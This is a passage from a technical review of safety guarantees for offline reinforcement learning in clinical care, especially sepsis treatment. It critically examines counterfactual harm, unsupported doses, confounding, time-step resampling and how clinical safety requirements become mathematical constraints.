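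Li and colleagues tested the method on 8,916 synthetic patients with HIV, with five years of monthly records each. A comparison policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. Depending on β and ρ, their method reduced the harm rate to between 6.5% and 13.0%, and the average outcome to between 4.90 and 5.70. The harm rate should depend on ρ, but they report the same rate for the comparison policy at all three values of ρ they tried, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the choice of ρ. The method also compares outcomes one step at a time, so a treatment that makes a patient worse today would count as harmful even if it saves them next week.

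### Do decisions need counterfactuals?

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that decisions should not depend on this kind of harm. They think a doctor should choose the treatment that gives patients with the same known characteristics the highest chance of recovery. If every doctor does so, more patients recover than under any other rule that uses the same information.

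Dawid and Senn take an example from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who favour the counterfactual approach. In a trial, 49% of men recover with a treatment and 21% without it. Mueller and Pearl combine the trial data with records of what patients chose for themselves, and in this example they can conclude that the treatment benefits exactly 49% of men and harms exactly 21%. Dawid and Senn consider the necessary assumptions implausible in practice. A doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit would withhold the treatment, because 3 × 21 is more than 49, and recovery would fall from 49% to 21%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

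Their objection also applies to limits on the worst case. In the trial where survival rises from 60% to 70%, suppose nothing distinguishes one patient from another. The treatment could harm up to 30% of them, so a 10% limit on worst-case harm allows a hospital to treat only a third. Survival is then 63.3%, so nearly seven more patients in every 100 die than if the hospital treated everyone, even though the treatment may harm no one.

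Others have argued that preferences about counterfactual harm are incoherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. Someone forced to play Russian roulette must choose between a gun with a one-in-six chance of killing them and a gun with a one-in-seven chance. In 14% of all cases, the safer gun spares a player whom the other would have killed, and in 12% it kills a player whom the other would have spared. A person who gives lives saved half the weight of lives lost would therefore choose the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

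Koch and colleagues reply that a choice based on the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. A judge may release a defendant or demand cash bail, which can lead to detention. If bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants but causes one for 12%, the judge may reasonably give more weight to the harm that the court causes. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the decision-maker ranks complete sets of potential outcomes, not just the outcomes that occur.

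This answers the charge of incoherence, but not the point about lost recoveries. A patient who only wants to survive will choose a 70% chance of survival over a 60% chance, regardless of how the treatment would affect other patients. Giving extra weight to harm is easier to defend when an authority imposes the action, as in the bail example, than when patients can choose for themselves.

Koch and colleagues also restate the result that data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual preference only if the preference is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. With two options, every preference of this form leads to the same choices as an ordinary preference that ignores counterfactuals. So when the decision is whether to treat, a concern about counterfactual harm either does not change the choice or depends on something that the data cannot show. With three or more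 options, such a concern can change the choice in a way that the data support.

Both sides can agree that it helps to learn more about each patient. Suppose half the patients in the trial are severely ill, and the treatment raises their survival from 20% to 50%. The other half are mildly ill, and it lowers their survival from 100% to 90%. The overall rates are still 60% and 70%, but applying the formula to each half narrows the range for the share of patients killed by treating everyone from 0–30% to 5–15%. Dawid and Senn's rule would now treat only the severely ill, which raises overall survival to 75% and lowers the largest possible share of patients killed by the treatment to 10%.

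## When do the assumptions behind a guarantee fail on clinical records?

A guarantee limits harm only if its assumptions hold, and four of them are hard to satisfy with clinical records. The records have to contain enough examples of the treatments the new policy would choose, which an analyst can check by counting. They have to include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. The states and time steps have to reflect what happened to patients, and in what order. Finally, future patients have to resemble past ones. The last three assumptions are harder to check, and when they fail, an estimate can be wrong even if it is precise and stated with high confidence.

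### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

Counting records shows which doses have little data in a given state, but not what those doses would have done. ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark that Gross analysed with COOL-MC, has 713 states for living patients and 25 dose combinations, or 17,825 state-dose pairs. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) explains that the benchmark estimates what happens next only for pairs that occur more than 20 times in the records. The other 87% of pairs are unsupported, so their effects have to be assumed. By default, an unsupported dose acts like the average of the supported doses in the same state (the *mean rule*). The software also offers a *terminate rule*, under which every unsupported dose kills the patient.

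A policy that picks doses at random has a survival rate of 78.0% under the mean rule, almost the same as the clinicians' 78.2%. Under the terminate rule its rate is 0.8%, because it almost always picks an unsupported dose before the stay ends. Neither figure measures what random dosing would do to real patients.

Alif and colleagues propose reporting an interval instead. Let p be the probability that a policy uses at least one unsupported dose during a stay. Stays without such a dose have the same survival rate whatever the rule. The patients in the remaining stays could at worst all die and at best all survive, so

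survival under the terminate rule ≤ true survival ≤ survival under the terminate rule + p.

The table shows five policies. BCQ is a standard offline learning algorithm, once confined to supported doses and once not.

| Policy | Stays with an unsupported dose (p) | Survival if such doses kill | If they act like average doses | If they always save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy confined to supported doses | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
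| BCQ, confined | 0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ, unconfined | 13.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random doses | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

Although the hospital knows how many of its patients survived, the benchmark cannot recover that figure for the clinicians' row from the supported pairs alone, because it discards what happened after rare doses.

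The interval shrinks if we assume *no hidden benefit*, meaning that giving an unsupported dose once, and then continuing with the policy, is on average no better than giving the supported doses that the mean rule averages. The mean rule then gives the upper end of the interval. The assumption is plausible where doctors avoid a dose because it usually does worse, but less so where they avoid it out of habit or because it is new. We cannot test the assumption with the records, because they lack the outcomes of unsupported doses.

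Alif and colleagues certify one policy as better than another if the lower end of its range is above the upper end of the other's. In the table, the best confined policy is certified as better than unconfined BCQ without any assumption (at least 87.5% against at most 83.8%). Confined BCQ is certified as better than unconfined BCQ only under the assumption that there is no hidden benefit, and then by just 0.2 points. Without that assumption, no policy is certified as better than the clinicians, because the upper end of the clinicians' range is 89.2%.

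They trained policies with 20 methods on each of 50 simulated datasets and compared the policies in pairs. When at least one policy in a pair used unsupported doses, they could certify 46.3% of comparisons with the assumption and 6.6% without it. Judging from the table, the second figure is probably so low because learned policies often differ by a few points of survival, whereas using an unsupported dose in 13% of stays makes the interval 13 points wide. Even a small violation of the assumption reduces the first figure. If unsupported doses bring a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit, it falls to 24.9%. For unconfined BCQ, that tenth is less than 0.4 points of survival.

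The simplest remedy is to confine the policy to supported doses. Its value is then the same under every rule, but this rules out finding that a rare treatment is better. Estimation error also remains. Alif and colleagues used a sepsis simulator with known dynamics. When they used the true probabilities for supported doses, none of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. When they estimated those probabilities from 2,000 to 10,000 simulated stays, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong, mostly between two policies that used only supported doses. With valid 95% confidence sets for the probabilities, the intervals covered 94% of the possible range and no comparisons were certified.

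### When sicker patients receive more drug

Suppose 1,000 patients received either a high or a low dose of a drug, and doctors usually gave the high dose to the sickest.

| | High dose: patients | High dose: deaths | Low dose: patients | Low dose: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

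The high dose lowers mortality in both groups. If everyone received it, 22.5% of patients would die, compared with 30% if everyone received the low dose. But if the records omit severity, an analyst sees only the bottom row. The estimated probability of each dose is 50% for everyone, every importance weight is 2, and the estimated mortality is 33% for the high dose and 18% for the low one. Severity is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) expresses the problem in symbols. The records show p(y | x, a), the distribution of outcomes y among patients with recorded features x who received action a. A policy's value depends on p(y | x, do(a)), the distribution if someone assigned a regardless of the usual reasons for choosing it.

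With a million patients, a 95% bound would lie very close to 33%, and its proof would be correct except for the false assumption. Nobody could detect the error from the records either, because a drug that really did kill 33% of patients could produce the same bottom row.

Epidemiologists use a partial check called *covariate balance*. They weight each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment received, then compare the recorded features of the treatment groups. If the probabilities are right, the groups should look alike. In the example, correct weights turn the 400 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients on the high dose into the equivalent of 500 of each, which matches the whole population.

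Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the usual sepsis data, with 25 dose combinations and up to 18 four-hour steps. On test data, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps. For fluids alone, with five dose levels, the improvement lasted four steps. One reason is that 25 choices at each of three steps allow 15,625 sequences of doses, so hardly any two patients have the same sequence.

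Analysts often control extreme weights by capping them or dividing by their average. With both methods, the weights appeared to help throughout the stay, but Spear and colleagues show that this is misleading at later steps. Once every weight has reached the cap, for instance, all patients count equally, so the weighted comparison is the same as the unweighted one. They conclude that either the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy to assess them.

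They also describe balance as a test for hidden confounding, which overstates what it can detect. If the records in the example contained only age, and age had nothing to do with dose or severity, the age groups would balance perfectly but the estimate would still be wrong. A failed check is a good reason to distrust a guarantee, but passing gives little evidence about factors that nobody recorded.

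*Sensitivity analysis* estimates how wrong the answer could be. As Steier explains, the analyst sets a limit on how strongly an unrecorded factor could influence the result, then calculates the range of policy values compatible with that limit. A common choice is to let the true odds of receiving a treatment differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor Γ. In the example, the estimated odds of the high dose are 1 to 1 for everyone. With Γ = 4, the true odds for any patient can lie between 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, so each weight can lie between 1.25 and 5. The weights must still add up to 1,000 patients. Giving the deaths the most and the least weight these rules allow yields the following ranges.

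| Assumed limit Γ | Deaths if everyone gets the high dose | Deaths if everyone gets the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 33% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 27.5–41.3% | 15–22.5% |
| 4 | 20.6–58.1% | 11.3–45% |
| True value | 22.5% | 30% |

With Γ = 4, which is the true strength here, the ranges overlap and the analyst correctly concludes that they can't tell from the data which dose is safer. With Γ = 1.5, the ranges don't overlap, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the low dose is safer even after allowing for some confounding. Γ can't be determined from the data, so people who know how doctors decide have to choose it. In a long stay, the uncertainty applies to every dose and the ranges widen quickly.

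An estimate can also be wrong for other reasons, even when a sensitivity analysis is reassuring. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose antithrombotic drugs, which prevent blood clots, for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Rhee scored each policy with *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a model on the records to predict the policy's return. One learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), equivalent to about 0.06 of a grade on a disability scale from 0 to 6. The E-value, a standard sensitivity measure, was 18.37, which suggests that only an extremely strong unrecorded factor could explain the advantage. But when Rhee adjusted each patient's outcome by subtracting the outcome predicted from their condition at admission, the advantage shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

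Rhee attributes this to baseline severity hidden in the reward, but that explanation is incomplete. Subtracting a prediction made at admission lowers every policy's average by the same amount, so with perfect estimation it could not change the difference between two policies. The revised reward also omitted an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, and those omissions could change the difference. Even so, an apparent benefit that depends this much on how the analyst defines the reward is weak evidence that patients would do better.

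Better records reduce confounding, especially if doctors note why they chose a dose. Randomising the treatment removes it.

### States that combine different patients

Developers can create the same problem themselves by merging patients into coarse states. In the example, the correct weights for a policy that always gives the high dose are 1.25 for severely ill patients and 5 for mildly ill patients. Merging both groups into one state has the same effect as never recording severity.

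*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves a general version of this for a single decision. Merging patients into one state is harmless exactly when, for each action, all the merged patients have the same weight. Otherwise the merged records are compatible with more than one value for the policy, however many patients there are. A set of states that is adequate for evaluating one policy may therefore be inadequate for another. Whoever holds the original records can check this condition by comparing weights within each state, but not for a factor that nobody recorded.

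When Alif and colleagues hid diabetes from the states in their sepsis simulator, 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when they hid nothing. When they also hid blood glucose, 9.8% were wrong, so the error rate does not always rise with the number of missing variables. The intervals for unsupported doses did not prevent these errors, because they take the states as given.

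### Time steps that reverse cause and effect

Nurses and doctors record measurements and change doses at irregular times, but most learning algorithms are designed for regular time steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had converted their data to fixed intervals. Sepsis studies mostly use the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks.

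Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 75 mmHg all morning. At 1 p.m. it falls to 50, at 1:15 a doctor starts a vasopressor, and by 3 p.m. it has risen to 80. The two afternoon readings average 65. A developer can pair the afternoon dose with a state in two ways:

- **The same block.** The doctor appears to have started the drug at a pressure of 65, a number that already includes the drug's effect. This is *look-ahead bias*. A policy in use has to choose the dose before that effect exists.
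- **The block before.** The doctor appears to have given the drug to a patient with a normal pressure of 75, after which the pressure fell to 65. The drop that prompted the treatment now looks like its result.

Shengpu Tang and colleagues described the look-ahead problem in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 and recommended using the previous block, which removes the look-ahead but can introduce the reversal. Frost and colleagues measured how often the reversal happens among intensive-care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They looked for glucose readings followed by a change in the insulin rate. When the reading and the change fell in the same one-hour block, the conversion reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases, and wider blocks did worse. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

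Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences in a simulated trial of 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. To produce the dataset, a program trained to act as a competent clinician adjusted the patients' insulin at random intervals. They trained three algorithms on the original data and on versions with 10-minute, 2-hour and 4-hour steps, then ran the resulting policies on the virtual patients.

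The policies trained on the original data did best. With 4-hour blocks, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithms trained on the original data. Fitted Q-evaluation on the 2-hour and 4-hour data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, although its predictions on the original data were reasonably accurate. An analyst who tests a policy only on the blocks used to train it can therefore get a good score for a policy that is worse than current care.

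The best remedy is to keep the real times and use a *semi-Markov* model, in which each action lasts as long as it did in reality. The discount then depends on the elapsed time τ, so the algorithm learns from r + γ^τ V(s′) instead of r + γV(s′). Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted three existing algorithms this way in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*. In test environments with variable timing, only the adapted versions learned the best policy. The researchers also tried these versions on records of warfarin dosing for stroke prevention. The approach is still rare in medicine. In the simulated trial, the intervals had nothing to do with the patient's condition, but real doctors return sooner to patients who are getting worse, so the timing itself is informative and a possible source of confounding.

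Shorter blocks are a less radical remedy. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, using the previous block as the state. They concluded that policies with 1-hour and 2-hour blocks were the best and most stable overall, at least when the algorithm used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour. When a neural network learned this estimate during training, they found no consistent pattern.

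The differences were small. On 1-hour test data, where 100 means every patient survives, the 1-hour policy scored 95.8 and the 8-hour policy 93.3, against 94.1 for the clinicians. The 95% intervals for both policies included the clinicians' score. Using shorter steps to improve the timing also reduces support, leaving less usable data to test a new policy, because the policy has more chances to disagree with the doctors. Sun and Tang measured this with the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. For the policies with a fixed estimate, it was over 300 on 8-hour data but at most 50 on 1-hour data, from a test set of about 2,750 stays.

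### When the patients or the treatments change

A policy can become unsafe when the mix of patients changes, even if the drug works as before. In the earlier example, the high dose kills 22.5% of patients when half are severely ill. In a hospital where 90% are severely ill, it would kill 36.5%, so a valid certificate for a limit of 25% would not apply there. If the records include severity, the hospital can see the difference in advance and reweight the old data to match its own patients.

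Reweighting does not help when the treatment itself changes. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, and the fluids, drugs and monitoring around a given vasopressor dose may have changed since. Researchers cannot tell from the records how much this matters until newer outcomes arrive. The obvious remedy is to discard old data, but this shrinks the sample. Rhee used only admissions after a 2018 guideline had standardised practice, which reduced a registry of 129,033 patients to 44,894.

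Developers can also test a policy on records from other hospitals. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when patients with septic shock should start vasopressin, usually a second vasopressor, and tested the rule on records from hospitals outside its training set. Starting earlier than usual was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital, according to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist quoted there, accepted that earlier vasopressin improves outcomes but cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Agreement across hospitals makes a result less likely to be specific to one population. It is weaker evidence against confounding, because doctors at different hospitals may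 share unrecorded reasons for starting a drug early.

### A policy that stays within the data

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, tried to build support into the learning algorithm. Restricting doses alone is not enough, because a series of familiar doses can still lead to a condition that the records hardly cover. Their method therefore restricts both states and doses:

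1. A classifier called the *guardian* learns which combinations of state and dose lie within the data.
2. A model fitted to the records predicts how patients respond.
3. The algorithm maximises predicted reward while limiting how often the policy is predicted to leave the guardian's region. It also limits the predicted costs of low oxygen saturation (below 92%) and low urine output (below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour).

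The first guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ − β, a patient's trajectory stays in the region supported by the data for a chosen number of steps. Here δ allows for errors in learning the region, and β is the accepted chance of leaving it. The second guarantee is about safety. If the developer tightens the cost limits enough to offset errors in the response model, the policy meets the original limits, which apply only to average cost, with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ.

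The size of the model's errors is the difficulty. With n patient measurements and m doses, the bound on them contains the term

√( ln(1/δ) / (N × h^(2n+m)) ),

where N is the number of records and h, the bandwidth, sets how different two records can be and still count as similar. Yan and colleagues used 13 measurements and two doses, so the exponent is 28. With h = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the term falls to 0.1 only with about 80 billion records. Their 18,923 stays, with at most 18 four-hour blocks each, provide about 340,000. The experiments also replaced the classifier and response model in the theorems with simpler approximations, so the good results do not come with a meaningful numerical guarantee.

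The guardian raised the rate at which the policy matched the doctors' doses from almost zero to about 55%. The states the policy reached in simulation also stayed close to those in the records.

Yan and colleagues' main result is a 78% reduction in estimated mortality, from 6.32% under the clinicians to 1.38% under the new policy. No patient was treated under the new policy. Instead, they started from real patients' states, let the policy choose doses, and used a nearest-neighbour model to predict each next state from similar patients in the records. The 1.38% is the share of these simulated patients who reached a state representing death. They had also trained the policy on the same kind of model. If the model underestimates the danger of some dose, training will favour that dose and the evaluation will underestimate its danger too. The reported variation of about half a percentage point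 comes from five training runs and doesn't include this error.

The comparison may also set a real death rate against a simulated one. The clinicians' 6.32% is close to the 5.9% mortality that Sun and Tang observed in a similar group from the same database. A fairer test would run the clinicians' policy through the simulator too, and would use a model fitted to a separate set of patients.

That test would not remove the confounding. Even if a model stays within the data, its estimates still reflect the doctors' unrecorded reasons for treating similar patients differently. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the guardian would accept both doses because 500 patients received each, and the estimated mortality for the high dose would still be 33% instead of 22.5%.

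## Can a clinical safety requirement be written as a mathematical constraint?

Clinicians worry about events, such as a patient's blood pressure staying dangerously low while nobody treats it, but the guarantees described so far limit numbers. Someone has to define a number that represents the event, and if it does so poorly, neither more data nor a better proof will correct the mistake.

### From hazard to evidence

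Safety engineers normally list the hazards, write a requirement to control each one, turn the requirement into something a developer can build and test, and collect evidence that the finished system meets it. The result is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adapted this process to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Developers return to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a problem.

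The translation happens in the second stage of AMLAS. In one example, a driving system must identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position. For the image-analysis component, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what the written requirements specify. The gap matters more as machines take over decisions from accountable people. A doctor can interpret "treat low blood pressure promptly" at the bedside, but a developer has to choose the numbers in advance. AMLAS organises clinical judgement but still depends on it, because it checks those numbers mainly through expert review and simulation.

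Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) followed a similar route for vasopressors in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*:

1. **Hazard.** Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers examined the planned workflow with prompts such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". They identified six hazards, including a sudden large change of dose. These drugs act within minutes, so a sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm.
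2. **Requirement.** Sudden changes in the recommended dose should be close to clinicians' practice.
3. **Constraint.** They defined a sudden change as more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive steps and added a penalty for it to the function that training minimises. They also gave the policy the change from the previous dose as an input.
4. **Evidence.** In records of 2,160 patients, clinicians made such a change for 3% of patients. The original learned policy recommended one for 35%, and the modified policy for 8%.

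Jia and colleagues conclude that the modified policy meets the requirement. But 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and the requirement gives no number for "close". The threshold also separates jumps that are almost equally abrupt for the patient. Doses come in five levels, with medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from no drug to the top level is 0.786 and counts as sudden, while a jump from the lowest nonzero dose to the top level is 0.746 and doesn't.

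AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, where a developer can compare each output with a correct answer. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it for reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, because the safety of one action often depends on the whole sequence of actions. In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions. In 500 random trials, it succeeded 60.8% of the time, averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 5.4% of missions. In 250 trials that began near the obstacle, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements.

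The targeted test was worthwhile, but one requirement had already become weaker when it was translated into a measurement. The limit of 20 steps applied to every mission, while the tests measured an average. Many missions could have taken more than 20 steps even with an average of 15.5.

### The AI Clinician's hazardous scenarios

Festor and colleagues applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four scenarios, which cover giving too little or too much of each drug. They then counted how often clinicians' decisions matched each scenario across 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. In the table, MAP is mean arterial blood pressure, and CVP is central venous pressure, the blood pressure in the large veins near the heart. Both are in mmHg.

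| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Decision points with this condition | Hazardous decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Excess vasopressor | MAP above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Missing fluid | MAP at most 55, CVP at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.9%) |
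| Excess fluid | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, over 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians in every scenario except missing fluid, where the difference was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy, subtracting 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision. They chose this penalty by trial and error.

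| | Hazardous choices | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original policy | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained policy | 18,929 | 1.9% |

(The clinicians' rows in the first table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total in the second. Some decisions may belong to two scenarios, or one figure may be a misprint.)

The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original policy. This reduction is not a guarantee, because nobody set a limit for the policy to meet, and 18,929 hazardous choices remained. The total counts every hazard equally. Untreated low pressure makes up about 70% of the clinicians' hazardous decisions, so the comparison depends mostly on whether that rule is right.

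Festor and colleagues report that retraining hardly reduced performance. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians, and they note that some fall was inevitable because the penalties lower the score. But if survival and death still scored +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives, which is implausible, so these estimates are weak evidence that retraining hardly reduced performance. The study also did not assess what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions.

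### Did the clinicians err, or did the rule lack context?

Clinicians broke the rule more than half the time when a patient's blood pressure was below 55. They may have made mistakes, for instance because busy staff responded late. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment was limited or withdrawn, and they think the remaining under- and overdosing should mainly result from time pressure, scarce resources or other unrecorded factors.

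The clinicians may instead have known something the rule doesn't include. Festor and colleagues trained a model to predict which decisions would break the rule. The untreated patients tended to have less organ failure, lower lactate (high lactate is a sign of poor blood flow to the tissues) and no sedation. Doctors may have decided that these patients were tolerating a low pressure. Some patients at the end of life also remained in the data. The rule is also meant to prevent *sustained* low pressure but covers only one time step, so a doctor who waits briefly and then treats still breaks it once.

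The retrained policy recommended more low-dose vasopressors. This would protect patients if the clinicians had been wrong, but if they had been right, the penalty would have taught the policy to medicate people who were doing well without the drug.

The differences between treated and untreated patients suggest that a substantial share of the 15,630 decisions were deliberate, but they don't show that any particular decision was correct. Comparing death rates wouldn't show this either, because healthier patients are more likely to survive anyway. It would be better to have independent clinicians read the notes for a random sample of 400 cases. If the notes give the doctors' reasons, the clinicians could estimate the share of justified decisions to within about five percentage points.

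Clinical error is a more convincing explanation for excess fluid. Clinicians tended to give large volumes to patients who were producing little urine. Festor and colleagues say this common practice may be harmful and may not help the kidneys.

### One requirement written three ways

Suppose the rule about untreated low pressure is correct. Let H be the number of time steps in a patient's stay that break it, and let G be the return. A developer can put the rule into the learning problem in at least three ways.

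| Form | Mathematical problem | When the policy may leave low pressure untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximise E[G − 30H] | Whenever the expected benefit exceeds 30 points |
| Limit on expected cost | Maximise E[G] subject to E[H] ≤ d | In any pattern that averages at most d steps per stay |
| Forbidden action | Maximise E[G] subject to H = 0 for every patient | Never |

A penalty determines how large a gain in survival must be before the policy will violate the requirement. If survival scores +100 and death −100, a 30-point penalty for withholding treatment equals 15 percentage points of survival (ignoring the discount). The policy will still withhold treatment wherever the data suggest that doing so raises survival by more than that, and in a state with few records, such a difference can arise by chance. A penalty above 200 points would outweigh any effect on survival, although the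 policy might still accept one violation to avoid several later.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong choice for a non-negotiable requirement. Sometimes no penalty produces the policy the developer wants. The following invented example has three available policies and a limit of 20 untreated steps per 100 stays.

| Policy | Survival | Untreated steps per 100 stays | Score with a penalty of 20 | Score with a penalty of 30 |
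|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 40 | 64 | 60 |
| B | 83% | 20 | 62 | 60 |
| C | 82% | 5 | 63 | 62.5 |

Policy B has the highest survival of the policies that meet the limit, but no penalty gives it the highest score. With a penalty below about 23 points, A scores highest and breaks the limit. With a larger penalty, C scores highest and one more patient in 100 dies.

Finding an acceptable penalty can also take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a neural network that had to set at least half of its parameters to zero, and they needed seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty. Methods that handle the constraint directly can need only one run. Some, for example, raise the penalty during training while the network breaks the limit and lower it when the network is well within the limit. Ramirez and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty weakens accountability, because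 cutting a penalty from 30 to 20 looks like routine tuning, while raising a stated limit from 5% to 10% is a decision that others can see and contest. They accept penalties for preferences that people are willing to trade off.

A limit on expected cost states the level but controls only the average. In the example above, a hospital could meet the limit by randomly assigning 43% of patients to policy A and the rest to policy C. Average survival would be 83.7%, better than under B, but the patients assigned to A would have twice the permitted rate of untreated low pressure. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple case in which, at each step, a program either stops or takes an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. With a strict limit of five units per episode, the best policy takes the action exactly five times. With an average limit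 of five, the paper's best policy takes it with probability 5/6 at each step, causing no damage in 17% of episodes and more than ten units in 13%.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) set out seven ways to state a safety constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and show how some of them are related. One useful relation is that the chance of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations:

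Pr(H ≥ 1) ≤ E[H].

If a policy averages at most 0.05 untreated steps per stay, at most 5% of patients ever go untreated. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this idea to build a cost function, so that capping the cost keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state within a chosen limit. With discounting, the probability can slightly exceed that limit unless the developer tightens the constraint. The constraint also rules out some policies that meet the probability limit. If 2% of patients each go untreated for four steps, the average is 0.08, so the policy fails even though fewer than 5% of patients go untreated.

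Forbidding the action gives the strongest result, but only for the action as written. The rule allows a policy to do nothing at a pressure of exactly 55. Below 55, the smallest dose of vasopressor satisfies the rule, as does 21 mL of fluid an hour (84 mL over four hours). These amounts may not be enough to raise the pressure. Festor and colleagues suggest that the retrained policy may give more low-dose vasopressors to correct untreated low pressure. But a low dose is also the smallest change that avoids the penalty, and their counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

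The three forms also need different evidence. A developer can verify a ban by checking that the software never recommends the forbidden action, whatever the reading. A limit on expected cost requires an estimate of how often patients would have low pressure under the new policy, and that estimate has all the problems of off-policy evaluation. The figure of 18,929 isn't such an estimate, because it applies the retrained policy to conditions that arose under the clinicians' treatment. A penalty doesn't set a limit that a developer could verify.

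### When should an action be forbidden?

Hard exclusions make sense for actions that are almost always wrong. A ban applies from the first patient and does not depend on importance weights or estimated transition probabilities. It can also stay in place when the policy is retrained, because a separate program can enforce it. That program should check the patient's actual reading rather than the AI Clinician's state, since a single state can include patients with pressures above and below 55. Clinicians can read such a rule in a minute and point out any problems.

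The main objection to a strict ban is that exceptions can be legitimate. After bleeding around the brain, arteries there can go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal. A ban on high doses at high pressure would block this treatment. Clinicians broke the low-pressure rule in 15,630 decisions. If even a tenth of those decisions were right, a ban would have blocked more than 1,500 correct decisions.

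The harm from a mistaken ban depends on what the program does next. If it substitutes the nearest permitted dose and a pump delivers it, the patient receives the wrong treatment. If it makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to a doctor, the patient loses only the program's advice.

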